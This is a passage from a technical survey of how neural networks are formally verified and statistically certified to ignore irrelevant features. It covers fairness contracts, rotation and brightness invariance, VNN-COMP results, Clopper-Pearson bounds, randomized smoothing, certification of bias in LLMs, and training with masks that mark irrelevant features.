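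In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) apply self-composition to contracts about protected attributes such as race. Their combined network has an extra output that is 0 if the two copies make the same decision and 1 if they don't, so an existing verifier only has to check whether this output can exceed 0. They tested networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 for the German credit data. They divided the inputs into one part for each combination of values of the categorical features, such as occupation and marital status, and counted the parts where the verifier proved there was no counterexample.

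The table gives the results for the contract in which only the protected attribute may differ. Khedr and Shoukry trained the networks in the last two columns with a penalty based on bounds, a method that a later section explains.

| Data | Parts certified, ordinary training | Accuracy | Parts certified, training with penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.77% | 84.55% | 97.86% | 82.33% |
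| German (credit) | 14.81% | 75.30% | 92.59% | 72.66% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47.22% | 68.30% | 100% | 65.08% |
| Law School | 34.16% | 87.60% | 70.10% | 84.90% |

These percentages are based on combinations of values, not people. A part fails if it contains even one counterexample, and it counts as much as any other part even if no real person belongs to it. The ordinary Adult network therefore didn't necessarily treat 98 percent of people unfairly. But only the COMPAS network trained with the penalty satisfied the contract on its whole domain.

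Another experiment shows how much a local check can miss. For one version of the contract, the verifier found no counterexamples near the training examples, but when it searched the whole domain, it could certify only 65.98 percent of the parts.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) generalises the construction by adding two small helper networks, which are built by hand instead of trained. For the bank, the input helper would take one application and produce a version for each channel. Each version goes through its own copy of the bank's network. The output helper then returns a number that is zero or positive if the decisions agree and negative if they don't. Boetius and Leue prove that the contract holds exactly when this number is never negative, which is a property of a single run of the combined network. The same method covers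 monotonicity and limits on how fast the output may change. The paper shows that these contracts can be written in a form existing verifiers accept, but it contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large a network the verifiers could handle.

They also point out that if a contract requires the same decision for any two applicants whose incomes differ by at most 1,000 dollars, a chain of small steps forces the same decision for everybody. The same problem appeared earlier with the image shifted one pixel at a time. The channel contract avoids it by keeping income fixed.

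Khedr and Shoukry's second type of contract lets numerical fields differ slightly, and the Adult network trained for it reached 100 percent. If all the numerical fields can vary this way, the chain argument implies that the network's output does not depend on them within each combination of categorical values. Its accuracy was still 82.34 percent, compared with 84.55 percent for the ordinary network, but few banks would want a loan model that does not use income.

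Global proofs have become more practical. Boetius and Leue report that researchers in 2017 found global robustness infeasible to verify with existing tools, but that specialised methods from 2020 and 2022 succeeded in verifying global fairness and robustness. Some of the gain comes from better ways of encoding the two copies of the network together. VNN-LIB 2.0 now gives solvers a standard format for queries about two copies.

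Other recent work proves that a network meets the contract for one person at a time. Tumlin and colleagues applied the NNV3 verifier to two networks for the Adult data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 50. When only the protected attribute changed, they certified 89 and 87 percent of the people they tested, in under a second each. When the other features could also change by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22 and 27 percent, and the larger network took about 99 seconds per person. The uncertified cases may include both real violations and cases that the verifier could not resolve.

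### Rotation and lighting

For images, the irrelevant change is often a transformation such as a slight rotation. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but because it has a finite number of pixels, those rotations produce only finitely many distinct images. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, use a tool called VeriVis to check them all.

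When an image rotates, each pixel moves along a circle and the computer rounds its position to the nearest point on the grid. The result changes only at angles where some pixel moves to a new grid point. VeriVis calculates these angles, sorts them and runs the model on one version of the image for each distinct result. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, it needs at most 95,496 runs. A brightness change that adds the same whole number to every pixel value has only 511 possibilities, from −255 to 255.

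Because VeriVis only runs the model, it doesn't need the parameters, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network. Pei and colleagues tested 15 systems, including five commercial image services, on 12 kinds of transformation. On average, the systems satisfied the contract for about 31.7 percent of the test images, and VeriVis found thousands of violations. Each proof is local to one image and depends on the rounding rule. A camera that is physically tilted records the scene again, so its picture may differ from all 95,496 versions.

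Later methods can handle continuous changes without listing them. NNV3 represents a set of images as a star set,

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is the original image, each v is a direction of change, and linear constraints limit the α values. For a brightness contract, one direction is enough: v₁ adds 1 to every pixel, and α₁ ranges over the permitted changes. NNV3 then pushes the whole set through the network layer by layer. Rotation is harder to express this way, because pixel values don't change along a straight line as the angle increases. A verifier would need a larger set that contains all the rotated images, and the extra images could prevent a proof.

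NNV3 also extends star sets to video. In a test on four-frame clips, Tumlin and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by up to 3/255 of its range. The verifier proved that the classification stayed the same for seven of ten clips and could neither prove nor disprove this for the other three.

### Explanations that are also proofs

Some explanations of a model's decision are themselves proofs of invariance. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, define a sufficient reason as a set of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. They distinguish three versions by what happens to the other features:

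- Baseline: the prediction stays the same when the other features take one fixed set of replacement values.
- Probabilistic: it stays the same with at least a stated probability when they take random values.
- Robust: it stays the same for every value they can take within a stated range.

In the small network, income is a robust sufficient reason for approving an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars, because the score is 1.2 for every channel. A robust sufficient reason guarantees that the decision doesn't depend on any of the features left out, even if they all change together. This guarantee is a local contract, so checking whether a set of features is sufficient is the same problem as verifying that contract.

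The baseline version is much weaker. Suppose an applicant who earns 20,000 dollars applies through a broker, and the bank uses the app as the replacement channel. The score is 0.7 through both the broker and the app, so income counts as a baseline sufficient reason for approval. But the network would decline the same applicant at a branch.

A sufficient reason that includes the channel doesn't prove that the decision depends on the channel, because one decision can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose every applicant earns at least 20,000 dollars. Applying through a broker then guarantees a score of at least 0.7, so "broker" alone is a sufficient reason for approval. For an applicant who applies through a broker and earns 60,000 dollars, "income is 60,000 dollars" is another. An explanation program could return either. To check the channel contract, the bank should test whether all the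 features except the channel form a sufficient reason.

Proving that a network meets the requirement is also easier than finding the shortest explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest robust sufficient reason in a ReLU network belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are harder than NP-complete ones. Even approximating its size is hard. They therefore train networks to return a short reason along with each prediction. For the robust version, training searches adversarially for values of the other features that change the prediction. The search can miss such values, so someone would still have to verify a reason before treating it as a proof.

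### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the broadest comparison of verifiers. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular benchmarks and nine additional ones. Each benchmark is a set of tasks, and each task combines a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, enough for 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets no points for answering "unknown".

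α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, and the benchmarks have grown to include VGG-16, a large image classifier, and a transformer that classifies images. But a place on the list of benchmarks doesn't mean that the tools solved all its tasks.

The results for NNV3, whose developers came fifth in both years, show the trade-off between precision and time. In one test, Tumlin and colleagues compared two of NNV3's methods with a commercial tool that uses interval bounds. The test used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with 20 tasks for each of two properties.

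| Method | Property 3: proved / violated / undecided | Property 4: proved / violated / undecided | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 / 3 / 17 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 0.06 to 0.07 s |
| Approximate star sets | 10 / 3 / 7 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 0.69 to 0.90 s |
| Exact star sets | 8 / 3 / 9 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 58 to 84 s |

The interval bounds proved nothing, as with the small network. The exact method proved no more than the approximate one, and it proved less on property 3, because it ran out of time on every task it left undecided.

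Results on image networks varied widely. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved all 25 tasks at each level of pixel change. On another benchmark of convolutional networks, it proved none of the 30 tasks, found counterexamples for 10 and left 20 undecided. Other verifiers may do better on these tasks.

Language models are much harder to verify. NNV3 doesn't yet support attention layers, which these models depend on, or models that generate text one piece at a time. Other tools support transformers, which removes the first obstacle, but a contract about tone would still need an exact description of every allowed rewrite. For models and contracts like these, the bank would have to use statistical evidence instead of a proof.

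### Rounding errors

Many verifiers ignore rounding, which matters most when a score is close to the threshold. An applicant who earns 30,000 dollars and applies at a branch has an exact score of 0.6, so a tiny rounding error could turn a proven approval into a refusal.

The problem affects counterexamples too. VNN-COMP's organisers told participants that some counterexamples from 2025 violated the property on one computer but not on another. They calculated the scores with no tolerance and again with a small one, and only fifth and sixth place changed. The problem matters more to an organisation that wants a proof about one particular network.

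If the checker tolerates inputs slightly outside the permitted range, one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a "counterexample" to the relaxed version. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

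The competition also cannot independently check most claims of a proof. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no verifier finds one, a mistaken proof can go unnoticed. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark in 2025 to expose rounding errors, and 3 percent of the verifiers' answers on it were wrong. The bank can reduce the risk by using a verifier that accounts for rounding or by proving a slightly stronger property, such as a score of at least 0.601 instead of 0.6. The margin must exceed any rounding error the network can produce.

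### Results change with the training seed

A proof applies to one set of parameters, so it no longer holds once the bank retrains the network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, show how much the result can change when only the random seed differs. They trained ten small image networks on handwritten digits and used α,β-CROWN to check whether faint noise could change the answer on each of 100 images.

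The networks were nearly equally accurate, averaging 99.468 percent with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one noise level, the verifier certified an average of 54.3 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. In a second experiment, with networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that proposed ways to increase certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. The comparison casts doubt on small improvements but doesn't refute them, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so some of the variation may come from how hard the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were.

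They also warn against training several networks and keeping the one with the best certified score. On the digits, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half (correlation of at least 0.966). On the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so a good score on one set of images was a poor guide to another. This is a problem for the bank if its evidence is the percentage of test applications with a local proof. It isn't a problem for a complete proof of the global channel contract, because such a proof covers the whole domain however the bank chose the network.

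### Standards and aviation guidance

Standards also cover formal proofs, though mainly as one kind of evidence among several. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. It is a methodology, so an organisation that follows it still has to choose the property, input domain and level of robustness it needs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust across the conditions it will operate in. It treats formal methods as a possible way to do this, alongside testing. A proof about the model would be only part of the case for approval, since the applicant must also justify the data, the intended operating conditions, and the software and hardware that run the model.

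## Statistical guarantees where proof is out of reach

Verifiers can't yet prove that a large language model ignores the tone of a complaint, but the bank can still put an upper bound on how often the model fails to do so. The bank draws counterfactual pairs at random, runs the model on both members of each pair, and calculates the bound from the number of violations.

### From clean tests to a bound

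As with the random tests earlier, n independent pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if each violates the contract with probability p. The bank doesn't know p, so it looks for the largest value at which a clean result would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 clean pairs, the bank can state with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 clean pairs, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. The confidence level means that if the bank repeated the exercise many times, at most 5 percent of its bounds would be too low.

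If some pairs fail, the bank can use the exact binomial interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the equations. For x violations in n pairs, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U solve

Σ (k = x to n) C(n,k) · p_Lᵏ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n,k) · p_Uᵏ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

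where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. At the upper limit, a result as good as the one observed would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. At the lower limit, the same is true of a result as bad as the one observed.

For four violations in 1,000 pairs, the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.02 percent. If the bank needs only an upper bound, it can replace α/2 with α in the second equation, which gives 0.91 percent. This bound is low enough for a contract that allows violations on 1 percent of pairs. With five violations, the bound would be 1.05 percent, so the bank would have to test more pairs.

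The bound applies only to the distribution from which the bank drew its pairs. If the bank sampled last year's complaints and rewrote them with a language model, the bound covers similar complaints rewritten by the same model. Fifty variations on each of 20 complaints don't count as 1,000 independent pairs. If the model's outputs are random, both runs of a pair should use the same seed so that differences due to chance aren't counted.

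Using the same test pairs to choose a model and compute its bound also weakens the bound, because the chosen model may have done well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem when choosing one of N candidate prompts for a model that blocks malicious inputs. It divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound by N, so that all N bounds hold together with the stated confidence. If the bank tried 20 prompts and the one it chose passed all 1,000 tests, the bound would be 0.60 percent instead of 0.30 percent.

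### Randomized smoothing

A low violation rate doesn't guarantee that a model meets the requirement on any particular input. Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee for a single input, but it replaces the model with a new one that takes a majority vote over the original model's predictions on noisy copies of that input. The usual reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

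Suppose a hospital wants a pneumonia classifier to ignore the brightness of an X-ray. One way to smooth it works like this:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the X-ray and shift the brightness of each by a random amount between −40 and 40 levels.
2. Run the original classifier, called the base model, on every copy.
3. Return the answer with the most votes.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound on that answer's true share of the vote, and abstain if the bound is not above one half.
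5. Convert the bound into a range of brightness changes that can't alter the result.

If 920 copies vote for pneumonia, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a true share of at least 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Now suppose another scanner makes the same image 16 levels brighter. Its copies range from −24 to 56 levels relative to the original image. This range shares 64 of its 80 levels with the old one, and the base model gives the same answers there. At most 20 percent of the vote can change, which leaves pneumonia with at least 70 percent. In general, if the share is at least p, a shift of a levels leaves at least p − |a|/80, so pneumonia keeps its majority whenever

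|a| < 80 · (p − 0.5).

With p = 0.9, the guarantee covers every shift of less than 32 levels, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its scale.

The hospital could also test each brightness level separately, as VeriVis does. Smoothing is more useful when there are too many possible changes to list, such as noise in every pixel. The standard version adds normally distributed noise to every pixel. Its guarantee covers every image within a certain distance of the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The size of this region depends on the amount of noise and the margin of the vote.

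The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the base model. The base model may answer "healthy" on the unaltered X-ray, or at one particular brightness level, and still vote for pneumonia on 90 percent of the copies. A hospital that certifies the vote but then uses the base model alone has no guarantee. But using the vote means running the classifier 1,000 times for each patient. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) rejects smoothing for language models because each answer would take orders of magnitude more computation.

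### Rotations and missing features

A small rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so it usually falls outside the region that pixel noise can certify. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, solve this by randomising the transformation itself, as in the brightness example. Their guarantee has the form

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in a stated range,

where g is the smoothed model and φ(x, α) is image x after a transformation of size α, such as a rotation by α degrees.

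The argument about overlapping ranges works for brightness because two shifts in a row equal a single shift. Li and colleagues call transformations with this property resolvable, and they include contrast and Gaussian blur. Rotation is not resolvable because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the computer has to estimate the new values. As a result, two rotations in a row produce a slightly different image from a single one. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles and calculate an upper bound on the estimation error for the angles in between.

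One method certified correct answers on 30.4 percent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. The figure is low, but the method was reported as the first with a nontrivial result on data of this size. Ordinary classifiers can also do badly on altered images. Random brightness changes of up to 40 percent cut the accuracy of a leading ImageNet classifier of the time from 74.4 to 21.8 percent.

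Smoothing can also drop features at random. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses this to check explanations that mark some features as important. In one example, a classifier recognised a goldfish from the most important quarter of a picture, but adding back one more patch changed its answer to "axolotl".

Their method keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero and averages the base model's output over many such draws. A feature can affect the result only in the draws that keep it, so adding or removing one changes the average for any class by at most λ. The gap between the top two classes can shrink by at most 2λ, so the answer stays the same for up to

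(gap between the top two classes) / (2λ)

added or removed features. With a gap of 0.8 and λ = 1/8, this covers three features. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but leaves the base model less information to work with. Xue and colleagues also choose their draws so that a small number gives the exact average, which removes the sampling error.

The bank already knows that it should ignore the channel, so it could more simply drop that feature every time instead of at random, although proxies such as the broker's fee would remain. Random dropping helps more when nobody knows in advance which features will change, as with the words of a prompt.

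*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Suppose each vote uses a random 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and someone has changed three tokens in the prompt. The chance that a vote includes none of the changed tokens is (90 · 89 · 88)/(100 · 99 · 98), or about 73 percent, so at most about 27 percent of the votes can change. A polite rewrite of a complaint may change most of its words, far more than such a guarantee can cover.

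### Certifying language models by sampling

Most certification of language models therefore leaves the model as it is and bounds its failure rate. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start from sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men and women. They exclude prompts where the group should affect the answer. Their specification is the probability

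Pr[D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0],

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts in a randomly drawn set, L is the language model, and D is a program that returns 0 if it finds no bias in the answers. This is a probabilistic contract whose postcondition compares several runs.

The randomness comes from a prefix the researchers added to the start of every prompt in a set. The prefixes were random tokens, random mixtures of known jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. The last kind requires access to the model's internals, so they used it only on open models.

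The evaluation covered nine models. It used 250 unfinished sentences about professions to compare men and women, and 48 stereotypes to compare Black and white people. Each certificate was based on 50 random prefixes and had a confidence level of 95 percent. The table shows the share of unbiased results for five of the models on the profession sentences.

| Model | No prefix | One fixed jailbreak | Random mixtures of jailbreaks (average bounds) |
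|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

GPT-4 looked almost perfect with the fixed jailbreak but not with random mixtures, which shows why the distribution matters. All these models are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current systems.

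Fifty samples can't support a guarantee above about 93 percent, because the two-sided interval starts at 0.025^(1/50) even if all 50 are clean. The best models in the study were therefore at or near the highest score they could get. Certifying 99 percent would take 368 clean samples. Each certificate also has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so around 12 of the 250 for each model could be wrong.

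The bounds also depend on D, which agreed with human judges only 76 percent of the time on the sentences about professions. A certificate of at least 93 percent therefore limits how often D reports bias, and people might find more or less. Some models scored well by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased because both groups get the same refusal.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for this kind of specification. The user describes how to build random prompts and what to check in the answers, and Lumos draws independent samples and calculates the confidence interval. It can express the bias contract above and also contracts about a single run of the model. In one test, with 95 percent confidence, the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information on randomly drawn adversarial prompts. The bank could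 use Lumos for contracts that must hold for 99 percent of complaints, which VNN-LIB can't express.

Sampling works poorly for very rare failures. Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. In one test at a temperature of 0.7, sampling found no harmful answers, so the lower bound on this probability was zero, although the true value was unlikely to be exactly zero.

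Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit on the probability of harm by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of the whole answer. They steer the model towards harmful answers, collect the ones they find and add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives them. The total is certain not to exceed the true probability of harm, though poor steering makes it a weaker lower limit. This method can show that a model violates a contract that allows at most one bad answer in a million, but it can't show that a model satisfies one, because the search may have missed other bad answers.

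### Certified Circuits

The same voting method can test an explanation of how a network works. A circuit is a part of a network thought to explain one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples and keeping the components that matter most, but swapping a few examples can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the components that remain in the circuit despite such changes.

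For image networks, they started with 50 pictures of one class. They deleted each picture with probability 0.6, searched for a circuit in what remained and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component if they could conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the search would select it more than 95 percent of the time. The number of changes to the dataset that the guarantee covers is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

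where τ is the 95 percent threshold, p_del is the deletion probability and the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one picture. For text tasks with GPT-2 Small, more aggressive deletion gave values of r from 8 to 59.

The published theorem states that a certified component stays certified after r changes, but the proof supports the slightly weaker claim that the search still selects the component in a majority of runs. If someone replaces one picture, the 60 percent of runs that delete that picture are unaffected, but the other 40 percent could change. A component that the search selected in 95 percent of runs could therefore fall to 55 percent, which is still a majority but no longer passes the 95 percent threshold.

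Only this stability is certified, but Anani and colleagues also observed that certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the best certified circuits used 34 percent of the components and reached 95 percent accuracy, while ordinary circuits used 70 percent and reached 83 percent. Certified circuits also did better on unusual pictures. However, accuracy was measured only on pictures of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to almost every picture would also score well.

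Many of the components discarded from the digital-watch circuit responded to hands and wrists, but the guarantee doesn't cover the removal of spurious features. Discarding them makes sense if only some of the pictures show a wrist. But if every pneumonia X-ray in a dataset has the same hospital marker, every X-ray in a random subset has it too, and a component that detects the marker could easily pass the test. A certified circuit can therefore still contain a shortcut, and the certificate doesn't show that the network's answers are invariant to anything.

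### When someone chooses the inputs

Sampled bounds assume that inputs arrive at random. Suppose the loan model approves every broker application for exactly 41,237 dollars, and that one application in 10,000 asks for this amount and would be declined through the app. A test of 1,000 random applications has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. The bank would then report a violation rate below 0.3 percent, which is correct for its usual applicants. But a broker who discovers the fault can request that amount for every client. An attempt to prove the global contract would have failed because of this amount, however rare it was.

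Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bias certificates don't cover the worst-case prefix, which an attacker would look for. Their random prefixes include jailbreaks, but the bounds describe average behaviour over those prefixes. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) likewise provides guarantees for random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, but not for changes chosen to cause a failure.

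Smoothing does protect against changes within its region that an attacker chooses. In the X-ray example, even an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly can't change the vote with a shift of less than 32 levels if the estimated vote share is right. That estimate has 99.9 percent confidence for each image, so up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts or other kinds of change, such as moving the hospital marker.

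Customers can also invalidate a sampled bound without meaning any harm. If they learn that angry complaints get faster replies, more of them will write angrily, and last year's bound will no longer apply.

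## Training with masks that mark irrelevant features

A test can show that a pneumonia network depends on the left-right marker in an X-ray, but the hospital then has to train one that doesn't. Training on the labels alone doesn't discourage this dependence, because the marker predicts the labels. The hospital can add a mask to each training X-ray, which is a grid of the same size with a 1 at each pixel that should not affect the diagnosis and a 0 everywhere else. Each training example then consists of an input x, a label y and a mask m.

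Researchers call this machine learning from explanations, because a mask records part of a radiologist's explanation of the image. Each X-ray needs its own mask, because a pixel that belongs to the marker in one X-ray may show lung in another. If an X-ray has no marker, its mask is all zeros and adds no requirement. If the hospital instead blanked out the masked pixels during training, the network would first encounter markers in new patients' X-rays, which come without masks and so can't be blanked out the same way.

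### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a network for responding to masked features. They measure the response with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Their loss function is

Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (m_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

where m_nd is the mask of example n at feature d, p_nk is the probability the network gives to class k, and θᵢ are the parameters. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is positive only where the mask is 1 and the gradient isn't zero. The third, called weight decay, keeps the parameters small, which makes the network's output change more smoothly.

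Ross and colleagues penalize gradients on irrelevant features rather than reward large gradients on relevant ones, because a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They chose a penalty over a strict ban because people draw masks imprecisely.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on examples held out from training. That works badly here because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the network's predictions no better than random guesses.

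One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponds to the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. When masks marked the squares as irrelevant during training, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

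### Why a zero gradient is not enough

The penalty checks the gradient only at the training examples. Let x₂ be the brightness of the hospital marker, and suppose that it is 0 in every training image from one hospital and 1 in every image from the other. Suppose also that the network's score for pneumonia is

(a score based on the lungs) + 0.3 · (3x₂² − 2x₂³).

The gradient with respect to x₂ is 1.8 · x₂ · (1 − x₂), which is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, but swapping one hospital's marker for the other's changes the score by 0.3.

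Forcing the network to be smoother would help. If the slope can change at a rate of at most c, a function that has zero slope at 0 and 1 can rise by at most c/4 between them, so c = 0.04 would limit the marker's effect to 0.01. However, weight decay smooths the whole network, so it would also stop the score from responding sharply to signs of pneumonia.

Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model whose smoothness is easy to adjust. Even with zero gradients at all the training points, the output can still vary with the irrelevant feature unless the model is very smooth. The proof relies on approximations, but an experiment shows the same effect in a three-layer network that classified points with two features, one of them irrelevant. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature close to each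 training point but curved between the points, and strong weight decay straightened it.

### Training on the worst change

Heo and colleagues therefore require the right answer even when the masked features change. Their loss function is

Σₙ { ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) }

where the maximum is over all changes ε of at most κ per feature, and ε ⊙ m means that only masked features change. The network has to do well on both the original image and the worst version of it. In the marker example, a κ of 1 lets training try the other hospital's marker and discover the jump of 0.3. A κ of 0.1 would reveal a change of only 0.0084.

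Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations:

- Averaging: add random noise to the masked features several times and use the average loss.
- Gradient search: change the masked features step by step in the direction that increases the loss, staying within κ. The researchers used seven steps. The search can miss the worst change.
- Interval bounds: let each masked feature take any value within κ of its original value and compute limits on every class score, as a verifier does. The loss then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others, so it is never smaller than the true worst case.

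Only the interval bounds can give a certificate. Suppose they show that, for one training image, the score for "pneumonia", the correct class, lies between 1.2 and 2.0 and the score for "healthy" lies between −0.5 and 0.9. Since 1.2 is greater than 0.9, the network gives the right answer however the marker's pixels change within κ, as long as the rest of the image stays the same. The certificate is a local contract about that image, so for a new patient someone has to mask the marker in the new X-ray and calculate the bounds again.

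Averaging has a weakness when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a number y. D irrelevant features are exact copies of y, and the one relevant feature equals y plus random noise with variance 1/K. If training adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

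With K = 10 and D = 10, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.5, and the ten copies have 0.05 each, or 0.5 in total. With D = 90, the relevant feature has a weight of only 0.1, and the copies have 0.9 in total. If the copies all dropped to 0 on a new example while the relevant feature stayed at 1, the prediction would fall to 0.1. The copies get more weight because their noise cancels out when the model averages them. The average of 90 copies has a variance of 1/90, so it predicts y better than the relevant feature, whose variance is 1/10.

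This problem is realistic because an X-ray marker covers many pixels that all indicate the same hospital. For this linear model, a squared-gradient penalty of matching strength would produce the same weights as adding noise. Making the penalty 100 times stronger would cut the copies' total weight from 0.9 to about 0.08. An exact search for the worst change would also work better than averaging over noise, because it would move all 90 copies in the same direction, so their effects would add up instead of cancelling. In a deep network, though, the search can get stuck before it finds the worst change, and interval bounds are loose, so Heo and colleagues also combine each method with the gradient penalty.

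### How well the worst-case methods worked

Heo and colleagues made Decoy-MNIST harder by filling more than half of each image with a colour that reveals the digit. They also used two sets of real photographs. One shows healthy and diseased plant leaves. Networks had learned to tell these apart partly by the nutrient solution in the background. The other comes from ISIC, a collection of skin images in which about half of the non-cancerous lesions, and none of the cancerous ones, have a colourful patch next to them.

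The table gives the average accuracy over groups of images, followed by the accuracy for the worst group. For the digits and leaves, each label is a group. For ISIC, the groups are cancerous lesions, non-cancerous lesions with a patch and non-cancerous lesions without one.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST (half-image decoy) | Plant leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5% | 71.3 / 54.8% | 77.3 / 55.9% |
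| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2% | 72.4 / 68.2% | 76.4 / 60.2% |
| Averaging | 29.5 / 19.5% | 76.3 / 64.5% | 77.1 / 55.2% |
| Gradient search | 67.6 / 51.4% | 79.8 / 78.5% | 78.7 / 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6% | 76.6 / 73.8% | 75.1 / 64.2% |
| Gradient search + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8% | 79.4 / 76.7% | 79.6 / 67.5% |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0% | 81.7 / 80.1% | 78.4 / 65.2% |

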